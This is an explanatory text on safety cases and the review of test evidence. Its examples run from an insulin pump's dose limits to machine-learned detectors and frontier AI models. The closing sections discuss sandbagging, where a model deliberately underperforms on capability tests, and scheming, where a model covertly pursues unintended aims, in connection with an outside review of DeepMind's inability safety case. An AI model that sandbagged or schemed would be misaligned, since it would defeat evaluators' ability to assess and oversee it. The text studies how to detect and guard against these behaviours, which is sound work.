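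The right decision depends on what kind of challenge remains. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting challenges, which offer evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting challenges, which give a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. A record of a 5-unit dose would rebut the claim that no dose exceeds 4 units. A suspicion that the rig misses pulses would only undercut the evidence for that claim, which might still be true. One valid rebuttal justifies rejecting a claim about every dose. An undercutting challenge requires better evidence or a narrower claim.

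### The record for the pump's 400 tests

Suppose the reviewer restates the pump's claim as "In automatic mode, with plenty of insulin in the reservoir and the sensor reporting whole numbers from 1 to 35, version 3.2 never commands more than 4 units after a reading." The dosing rules come from Sommerville, and the test records are invented.

| Question | Answer offered | Remaining doubt | Action |
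|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour: did the tests reach the limits? | The test list has a test at every boundary in the specification. | No test combines a steep rise in sugar with 17 to 20 units already given. | Test readings of 8, 8 and 32 with 20 units given. |
| Rigour: did the tests cover start-up? | All 400 tests began with the pump already running. | The software may use false earlier readings after a battery change. | Add tests that begin with a battery change. |
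| Rigour: would the tests reveal a fault? | They kill 171 of 190 mutants. | Four of the survivors change the dose calculation. | Write tests that kill those four. |
| Performance: do the results include every run? | The log has 412 entries. Twelve tests failed, then passed when repeated, and the tester blamed a loose cable. | Nobody measured the cable. | Measure it, and count the 12 as failures until then. |
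| Performance: would the rig register a large dose? | The rig has a current calibration certificate. | It might count two close pulses as one. | Weigh the liquid from 20 tests. |

Suppose the cable proves faulty, the weights agree with the pulse counts, and new tests kill the four mutants. After a battery change, the pump gives 4 units when the right dose is 1. That is within the limit, so the reviewer refers it to whoever is arguing that the pump controls overdose. But in the test with readings of 8, 8 and 32, the pump commands 5 units, so the claim is false even though the software did what the specification required.

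The team could try to narrow the claim. Under Sommerville's rules the two dose limits cannot conflict while the day's total is 15 units or less, so a claim restricted to that part of the day would survive. The pump would then have no argument against overdose for patients who have already had most of their daily insulin. The reviewer therefore rejects the claim. The team changes the specification so that the single-dose limit always applies, issues version 3.3, reruns all the tests on the rig, and runs all 1,071,875 combinations of readings and daily totals on the simulator. If no dose exceeds 4 units, the evidence supports this claim:

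"The dose calculation in version 3.3 never gives more than 4 units after a reading when the pump is in automatic mode, the reservoir has plenty of insulin, and the sensor reports whole numbers from 1 to 35. We ran every combination on the simulator and reviewed the code to check that the dose depends on nothing else. The pump commanded the same dose as the simulator in every test on the rig. We do not claim that 4 units is safe for every patient."

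The argument now uses the original 400 tests only to help show that the simulator behaves like the pump, and no longer to justify a claim about every dose. The tests still don't support a failure rate such as 0.0075, because the testers chose them by hand.

Narrowing a claim works better when the weaker claim is still useful. Regulators were not confident enough that the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but they were prepared to accept a claim of 10⁻³.

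Hawkins lists five ways for a developer to respond to a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, argue for more confidence in the disputed item, argue that the operators will deal with it, or monitor the system in service. He wants developers to challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it, before an independent reviewer sees it. If the pump's team had done this while writing the two dose limits, it could have corrected a sentence instead of issuing a new version.

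Hawkins also recommends keeping settled challenges on record, in a view that readers can switch on and off, to show why the argument took its present form. For the pump, the record would show why the single-dose limit comes last, which might stop a later engineer from reversing the order. He demonstrates his method on a simplified infusion pump and leaves validation on more complex systems to future work.

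### Review as a dialogue with rules

A record like the pump's leaves out how the two sides should argue. Yuan, Kelly and Tianhua Xu propose rules for this in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, adapted from dialogue games, which philosophers use to model fair debate. The proposer builds the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and the reviewer then attacks individual parts of it. The rules limit how the proposer may reply to each type of attack.

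| Reviewer's move | Example for the pump | Permitted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Why are 400 tests enough? | Justify the claim, add another claim or withdraw |
| Question | Did any test begin with a battery change? | Assert that one did, assert that none did, or withdraw |
| Request for information | Which settings file did the testers use? | Supply a claim, some context or an assumption |
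| Counter-argument | A service record contains a 5-unit dose. | Defend the claim or withdraw it |
| Resolution demand | One claim limits every dose to 4 units, while another lets the pump deliver whatever remains of the daily 25. | Withdraw either claim or explain why both can stand |

The reviewer can also just comment, a move that participants in the trials asked for. Only the proposer can withdraw, either to abandon a claim or to admit not knowing. Only the proposer can change the safety argument itself. Before handing the turn back, the proposer must respond to every move and ensure that every branch of the argument still ends in evidence. The rounds continue until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the proposer withdraws it.

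These rules make it hard to ignore an awkward question, but they don't ensure a good answer. A proposer could answer the challenge about 400 tests with "this is standard practice", and that would count as a reply under the rules. The reviewer would have to recognise that the reply is weak and challenge it in the next round.

A team at the University of York built a tool called DiaSAR that enforces the rules. It shows the argument as a diagram and the exchange as text. On the diagram, an exclamation mark marks a challenge, a question mark marks a question, and a dashed rectangle holds a counter-argument. In one example, the claim is that extensive testing shows no occurrence of a hazard, and the counter-argument is that an accident database shows one.

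In the final evaluation, two safety engineers each spent about an hour on set tasks, playing both proposer and reviewer, and then gave interviews. Both completed the tasks and commented favourably. Two usability experts worked through the tool without help and filled in a questionnaire, giving it an average score of 4.3 out of 5 for ease of use. Nobody compared the number of flaws that reviewers found with and without the tool.

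The participants did find that when a proposer withdraws one part of an argument, the tool does not highlight the other parts that depended on it. This matters for test evidence because, if the pump's team withdrew its 400 tests, the claim about maxDose could remain on the diagram with no sign that it had lost its support.

### Flaws in real safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases, two for European air traffic and one for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland. Two of the researchers read each case independently and then agreed on which of their criticisms were sound. They counted 29 fallacies in a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, 14 in a study of European airspace as a whole, and 2 in the waste store case.

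In the plan for closer spacing, for example, four statements supported a claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them said only that someone had specified parts of the training. The pump's team would make the same mistake if it cited the existence of a test procedure as evidence that the procedure was good.

Each reader found 26 or 27 of the 45 fallacies, but both marked only eight of the same ones. They differed partly because one reader stopped marking a recurring error. But even when both objected to ambiguous wording in the first case, they objected to different passages. A safety case that satisfies one reviewer may therefore still contain many flaws that another would notice.

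The numbers are weak evidence about safety cases in general, because the researchers chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. The researchers also judged only the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems.

Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies to help reviewers. Three apply directly to testing: using too small a sample, using an unrepresentative sample, and arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. They don't count the last as a fallacy when someone has searched thoroughly for counter-evidence and found none. Arguing from "No dose exceeded maxDose in 400 tests" may therefore be fallacious or reasonable, depending on how hard the testers tried to produce an excessive dose, which is the subject of Yuan and Kelly's question about rigour.

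A computer might find some of these flaws. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose translating each statement into formal logic and searching for suspicious patterns, such as an argument that a whole system is safe because its parts are, with no statement about how the parts interact. Another check would use a database to look up which subjects each cited standard covers. This could have caught Yuan and Kelly's use of a packaging standard to support tests of insulin doses.

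Such a program can detect a missing premise, but a careless writer can get past it by adding a false one. If the pump's team wrote "the tests represent every situation", the logic would be valid, but a human reviewer would still have to ask whether the statement was true.

### Evidence that safety cases work

Nobody has shown in controlled studies that reviewing arguments in these ways makes systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are safety-case researchers themselves, call the empirical evidence for the method's value weak. The main study of its effectiveness, by David Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on earlier publications and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues consider reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

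They give several reasons for the gap. Companies rarely publish safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same system twice so that researchers could compare methods. Accidents are also so rare that a study might run for years before enough occurred to compare the methods. Habli and colleagues sketch a comparison of three ways to justify airborne software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would ask how well engineers understood the hazards, then count safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues concede that such a study would be expensive and may not attract industry funding.

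Weak evidence of benefit does not establish failure, and Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have not measured most other safety activities either. The benefit should be compared with that of other uses of the same money, such as more tests or closer adherence to a detailed standard. It would be easier to find out whether a list of critical questions helps reviewers find flaws. Researchers could plant known flaws in several safety arguments and count how many each reviewer found with and without the list. Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial of this kind for their list of fallacies.

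Until someone has good results, a team has to justify a review by how long it takes and what it finds. For the pump, one extra test took twenty minutes and refuted the claim.

### When to add a different kind of evidence

More tests do not help if they would all share the same mistake, or if there are too many cases to cover. A team in either position should look for evidence from sources other than testing.

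For software, the usual candidate for additional evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Yuan and Kelly's scheme for the argument from formal verification has only one critical question, which is whether the analysts performed the verification properly. A reviewer should also ask whether the mathematical model represents the real system accurately enough, a doubt that Yuan and Kelly mention but don't include as a critical question.

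Testing and proof miss different faults. A proof about the dose calculation covers the rare combinations that testers overlook. Tests on a real pump might reveal problems that the proof does not cover because they are outside its model, such as a worn motor or a sensor that responds late.

Both methods depend on the specification, and the result of a proof depends on which part of it the analysts use. If they try to prove that version 3.2 never commands more than 4 units, the proof will fail, and a good tool will return a counterexample such as a jump from 8 to 32 with 20 units already given. They can still succeed in proving that version 3.2 follows Sommerville's rules, because those rules require the pump to deliver 5 units in that case. A summary that says only "formally verified" would not show which property was proved.

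### Conceptual and mechanistic independence

Two pieces of evidence support a claim better than one only if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Yuan and Kelly distinguish two kinds of independence, following Weaver and colleagues. Methods are conceptually independent if they rest on different theories. Testing and static analysis are an example, because only testing involves running the program. Methods are mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, as when a person and a program both review the same code. Conceptual independence generally matters more, because an error in a shared theory affects every method that uses it.

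Even conceptually different methods can rely on the same inputs. Yuan and Kelly give the example of a diagram showing the order in which a program executes its instructions. If the diagram were wrong, it would undermine every analysis that relied on it. For the pump, testing and proof are conceptually independent, but if the specification contained a wrong limit, neither would detect it.

Yuan and Kelly's critical question is whether the items of evidence are independent. They will rarely be completely independent, so a reviewer can learn more by asking what they share. The pump's tests and proof might share the specification, the software version, and an engineer who wrote both the expected doses and the formal requirement. The team could remove the last dependency by giving one of the two jobs to somebody else.

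### A testing leg and a verification leg

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much confidence a second line of evidence, or "leg", adds. The example is a safety system that should fail less than once in a thousand demands. The testing leg is a set of operational tests without a failure, and its weak point is the test oracle. The verification leg is a successful check of the system against its specification, and its weak point is the specification. An error in the specification makes an error in the oracle more likely.

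Multiplying the two legs' chances of being unsound ignores this link. If each leg had a 10 per cent chance of being unsound and the legs were independent, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 per cent. Littlewood and Wright warn that separate arguments may share mistakes, as separately written programs do. Suppose that 5 of the 10 percentage points come from the risk that a specification used by both legs is wrong. Both legs are then unsound whenever the specification is wrong, and the chance that both are unsound rises to about 5.3 per cent. Improving the rest of either leg could not bring that chance below 5 per cent.

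Littlewood and Wright represent the problem as a Bayesian belief network. Its variables include the true failure rate, the correctness of the specification and of the oracle, and the results of both legs. They use twelve numbers to express one expert's beliefs. They also make simplifying assumptions, for instance that the tests match real use perfectly.

In an example they consider reasonably plausible, adding the verification leg to the testing leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third. But they also found that a completely successful verification lowered the expert's confidence if the expert held certain beliefs.

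To see one way this could happen, suppose 1,000 pump designs have all passed their tests. In 850, the specification is right and the software is safe. In another 50, the specification is right but the software has a fault that the tests missed. In the other 100, the specification is wrong and the pump is unsafe. The wrong specifications leave out awkward rules, so it is easier to complete a proof that the software meets them.

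| Designs that passed their tests | Before any proof | Proof succeeds, but is hard with a right specification | Proof succeeds, and is equally easy with any specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification right, software safe | 850 | 425 | 765 |
| Specification right, software faulty | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification wrong, pump unsafe | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Share that are safe | 85% | 82.5% | 89.5% |

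In both cases, a successful proof rules out the 50 designs with faulty software. But when a proof is hard to complete against a correct specification, success also suggests that the specification may be wrong, and here that lowers confidence more than ruling out the faulty software raises it. With these numbers, proof raises confidence only if it succeeds for more than 60 per cent of the safe designs.

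Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that produce this effect. A reviewer can check for it without knowing how common it is, by asking what the team changed to make the proof succeed. If the analysts dropped the daily limit because the tool could not handle a running total, the proof's success is a reason to recheck the specification.

A formula can also lower confidence for no good reason. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim, so two separate legs at 90 per cent each would give 81 per cent, less than either leg alone. Multiplication suits an argument that needs both claims to be true, but not one in which either leg alone could support the conclusion. In December 2025 they stopped recommending that calculation for general use and proposed different formulas for different kinds of argument. They report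 that the new method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

When the largest remaining doubt is about the specification, the team should look for evidence that does not depend on it. A trial under conditions of use could show whether patients' blood sugar stays at safe levels, and a diabetes specialist could check the 4-unit limit against the needs of the smallest child who might wear the pump.

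## Applying the argument to machine-learned components and AI models

A diabetes specialist can check the pump's 4-unit limit because it appears in a written specification. If the maker replaced Sommerville's dosing rules with a neural network trained on patients' records, the rules would exist only as thousands of numbers set during training, and the specialist would have no written rule to check. A reviewer could still ask how rigorous the tests were and whether the testers performed them properly, but several of the answers that were adequate for the original pump would no longer be adequate.

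### Partial specifications, rates and code coverage

Developers often use machine learning for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. No engineer can list the patterns of pixels that make up a pedestrian, so the developer of a camera system supplies labelled images, which become much of the specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and the requirements they state a "semantic gap". It accepts that leaving requirements implicit in the data is convenient, but points out that doing so makes rare events such as accidents hard to assure.

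The requirements a team can state are often rates. One 5-unit dose was enough to refute the claim that the pump never commands more than 4 units. A detector that must find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians can miss one and still meet its requirement, so the testers need statistics to reject the claim that it does as well as to accept it.

Code coverage provides very little evidence about a neural network. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road may run nearly every line of the program. Any fault is likely to be in the numbers that training produced, which line coverage does not measure. *TensorFuzz* (2018) warns that the usual ways of measuring coverage do not apply straightforwardly to neural networks.

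A developer can sometimes enforce the critical rule in ordinary code instead of in the network. The pump's maker could let the network calculate a dose and have a few lines of code reduce anything above 4 units to 4. Testers could then check those lines as before. AMLAS allows a team to set less demanding requirements for a learned component when a conventional one provides redundancy. However, the limit would not show that the network calculates the right dose, and a pedestrian detector has no equally simple safeguard.

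### Verification under AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learned component alongside the component itself. It has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and each has an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. It mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 items of safety evidence that the process produces.

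Before verification, the team translates a requirement on the vehicle into requirements on the model. The vehicle's requirement might be that, at 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. From this, the team derives performance requirements, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and identifying anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The team also needs robustness requirements, which define the conditions under which the model must still perform as required, such as a stated range of lighting and any pose a person might take.

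"Accuracy" can mislead if it means the share of all frames that the detector classifies correctly. If people appear in 5 per cent of frames, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. A safer wording would set one limit on the share of pedestrians missed and another on false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They also note that some errors of the same kind are more dangerous than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

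AMLAS requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. They must not see the third, the verification data, because they could adjust the model until it got those images right without correcting the weakness behind the errors. The people who collect the verification data should try to break the model, for instance with an icy, foggy road and an oncoming car on the wrong side. How separate the two teams must be depends on how critical the model is, and a log records how the testers kept the data from the developers. If the developers learn which images the model failed on, those images are no longer independent, so the next round needs new ones.

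The argument built on the verification results closely resembles Yuan and Kelly's scheme. Its top claim is that the model meets one safety requirement. A claim below it is that the model meets the requirement on the verification data, and the team has to justify why that data represents enough of the operating environment. Two other claims are that verification was independent of development and that the test platform represents the vehicle's hardware well enough. AMLAS leaves the claim about the test platform undeveloped, even though a difference between the test set-up and the real system caused the Ariane 5 failure, so the team has to write that part of the argument itself.

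The pattern also allows formal verification, alongside tests or in place of them. The difficulty is proving something relevant. An analyst may be able to prove that the model's answer for one image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little from this about how the model will perform in rain.

The test oracle is usually a set of labels that people have attached to the images, and people make mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when it was scored against labels from three specialists who had settled their disagreements than when it was scored against their majority vote. A reviewer should therefore ask who labelled the verification data and how often the labellers disagreed.

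### An average rate and a rare subgroup

Suppose a detector must find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians, and the testers draw 5,000 independent images, each showing one pedestrian, at random from the roads where the car will operate. The table gives invented results. The last column is the lowest detection rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence, calculated separately for each row.

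| Group | Images | Pedestrians found | Rate | Lowest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 5,000 | 4,800 | 96% | 95.5% |
| Wheelchair users at night | 20 | 17 | 85% | 66% |

The average comfortably meets the requirement, but the second row barely affects it. If the detector had missed all 20 wheelchair users, the overall rate would still have been 95.7 per cent.

The 20 images are too few to show whether the detector meets the requirement for wheelchair users at night. A detector that finds exactly 93 per cent of them would miss three or more out of 20 about 16 per cent of the time, so the result could be bad luck. But a detector that misses a third of them could also produce this result. Even finding all 20 would not have been enough, because the zero-failure calculation requires 42 images without a miss to support a rate of 93 per cent. With three misses, it requires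 109 images.

These numbers soon become impractical. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that must recognise 43 road signs at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and at 8 levels of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They suggest checking which combinations have no images. To support a success rate of 93 per cent in every combination, the team would need at least 42 images of each, or about 708,000 in total, and the model would have to classify every image correctly.

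A reviewer who searches through many subgroups will also find some that look bad by chance. If the detector's true detection rate were 93 per cent in each of 100 subgroups, and each subgroup had 20 test images, about 16 subgroups would still have three or more misses. The team should therefore use the hazard analysis to name the subgroups that matter before testing, and collect extra images of them. Those images should come from different people and videos, because 20 frames of one person from one video would count as little more than a single test.

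Under AMLAS, verification data should concentrate on difficult conditions, but a score on images chosen for their difficulty does not estimate the rate on ordinary roads. The team needs a random sample to estimate the average rate and a separate, targeted sample for each important subgroup, and it should report the results separately.

Training data can have the same imbalance. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. If the test data had the same mix, the model could miss half of the women's cases and its overall detection rate would fall by only about 3 percentage points. A developer who cannot find enough cases of a subgroup can add simulated ones and justify the simulation, add a different kind of sensor, or narrow the claim. For the detector, narrowing the claim might mean the car does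 not drive itself at night.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to find a measure of rigour for neural networks that would serve the same purpose as code coverage. A network is made up of neurons, units that each compute a number from their inputs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network and 83.6 per cent in another. *DeepXplore* concludes that neuron coverage is a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage. But code coverage is a very weak baseline here, and a measure can vary between sets of tests without being related to the faults they find.

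*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several later criteria. One divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, explains the reasoning behind such criteria: if familiar inputs rarely put a neuron into some state, that state is more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs, so testers should try to trigger it.

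The main objection is in the title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the newest large experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues extended the question to language models. They applied a range of coverage criteria to five models built on the transformer, the design behind current language models, and compared the coverage added by inputs that cause errors with that added by inputs that merely contain noise. The difference was 0.32 per cent, so most of the apparent benefit of the error-causing inputs came from their being new.

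The criteria did better as measures of variety. Coverage rose as expected with one kind of diversity in 26 of 33 configurations, and with another kind in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model. Ren and colleagues give the increase as 4.56 per cent in one place and 3.35 per cent in another. They recommend coverage only as a complement to other methods, and warn about the amount of computation it needs on large models.

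In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question whether one leading criterion, NLC, measures coverage at all. NLC is based on how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. Kim and colleagues observe that adding tests can lower NLC, and that its value depends on the order of the tests. A developer could therefore change the figure by reordering the same tests, which would make it hard to defend in a safety case.

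Tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never run, but a neuron that stays below the threshold may still affect the output. Low neuron coverage is therefore a weaker warning than low code coverage. A neuron that exceeds the threshold once may also give a harmful value the next time. AMLAS cites *DeepXplore* as a source of evidence but states that the analogy with software coverage is not strict. For a pedestrian detector, a count of the tested combinations of weather, lighting and pose is easier to relate to a hazard than neuron coverage is, and a reviewer can check it by looking at the images.

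### Standards that are still changing

Standards in this area are still unsettled. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It is a publicly available specification, which is less established than a full international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

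Aviation has no finished equivalent, but a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had still not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until these documents are final, developers have to justify their own choice of tests, and they should record which draft they used.

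### Arguing from what a model fails to do

A pedestrian detector has a defined task, even though its safety requirements are incomplete. A general AI model, such as a large language model, can write code, answer medical questions and operate other software, and no specification covers all of that. Developers have therefore argued that a model is safe because it failed at dangerous tasks in tests, and so lacks the ability to cause serious harm by doing them.

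*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. Developers should test at least the risk models with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. They then choose proxy tasks that are feasible to test and should predict performance in a real attack. One example is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string.

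| Step | Example of a claim | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure. | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret. |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these challenges would also fail to help in a real attack. | A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks at which the model does badly. |
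| Evaluation | The model scored below the level of an apprentice. | The testers may not have got the best performance out of the model. |

These are capability tests rather than safety verification, because they don't check the model against a safety specification. The reasoning still has the same gap between a result claim, such as "the model scored below the threshold on these tasks", and a claim about the system, such as "the model cannot help a non-expert attack a power station".

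Even if 50 challenges are drawn at random from the attacks that matter and a model fails them all, a success rate as high as 5.8 per cent remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99.75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low rate may be reassuring for faults in a pump, but it does not amount to inability when an attacker can keep trying.

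### When failure is the result the developer wants

Performing the test properly is especially important in an argument from inability, because almost anything that goes wrong favours the developer. A missing tool, a badly worded instruction or a crash lowers the score, and the low score counts as evidence of safety. Goemans and colleagues call this underelicitation. They propose improving the instructions, tools and additional training until the testers see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little gain. They also want independent reviewers to read the transcripts of individual runs.

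Scoring can matter as much as effort. Suppose the safety case requires a model to solve fewer than 15 of 50 challenges, and it solves 10. If the checking program wrongly rejects correct answers in 8 other challenges, the true score could be as high as 18, in which case the argument fails. Suppose also that in 4 of the 10 solved challenges, the model found the answer in a file the challenge's author left behind by mistake. Counting this as cheating lowers the recorded score from 10 to 6. Excluding those runs makes sense for a claim about finding vulnerabilities in code. But a real attacker would benefit from a model that notices forgotten files, so the testers should report both scores and choose the scoring rule before they see the results.

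A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Goemans and colleagues discuss one form of this, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They considered it very unlikely in 2024 models. They proposed checking for it by training the model further on successful examples, but acknowledged that this might not reveal a hidden ability.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

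In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as tests on proxy tasks indicate.

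*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case on which six people spent about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method that one of the six, Robin Bloomfield, developed with Rushby.

Their first objections were to the claim. The safety case does not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reviewer who doesn't know the conditions of use cannot judge whether the tests resemble them.

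The reviewers then attacked the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is a billion dollars. The CrowdStrike crash meets it, with estimated losses of at least 2 billion in Britain alone, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that humans cannot cause such harm.

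The reviewers judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, which was that the model lacks such stealth in deployment. The tests of situational awareness had the same weakness. The stealth tests were also less independent of each other than one might expect from their number, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging. Two reviewers weighed the evidence with confirmation theory, the approach behind likelihood ratios. They found the exercise a helpful discipline but could not use its results directly, because the probabilities were too subjective.

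Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began, and the reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft. It had already answered part of the criticism in its published positions. It had written that defining severe harm "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. The reviewers reply that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to say which harms its case covers. DeepMind had also listed several defeaters and maintained that the case would hold in the near future despite them. The reviewers object that it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

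DeepMind's best defence may be that the reviewers judged its document by the standard for a deployment decision when, by their own account, they could not tell whether the company had used it for one or had written it as exploratory research. They praise the document's clear structure and the release of its tests, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. Some of their complaints are about departures from their preferred notation, which matter less than an undefined claim or a false premise. Nobody can currently be expected to prove that a model is not sandbagging, so it would be fairer to ask for strong evidence.

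A developer could make several improvements. It could name the exact system, including its tools and memory, and test it with the tools and oversight it will have in use. It could measure what people of different skill levels achieve on the proxy tasks, and set thresholds low enough to allow for later improvements in prompting. It could also give outside reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence. Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, because they doubt that tests of a model's behaviour alone can justify a deployment with severe consequences.

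The developer should also state in advance which observations would invalidate the argument. DeepMind and its competitors are working to make models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers find those abilities useful. A safety case that relies on a model lacking these abilities therefore needs a date for the next tests and a plan for restricting or withdrawing the model if the tests show that it has them.
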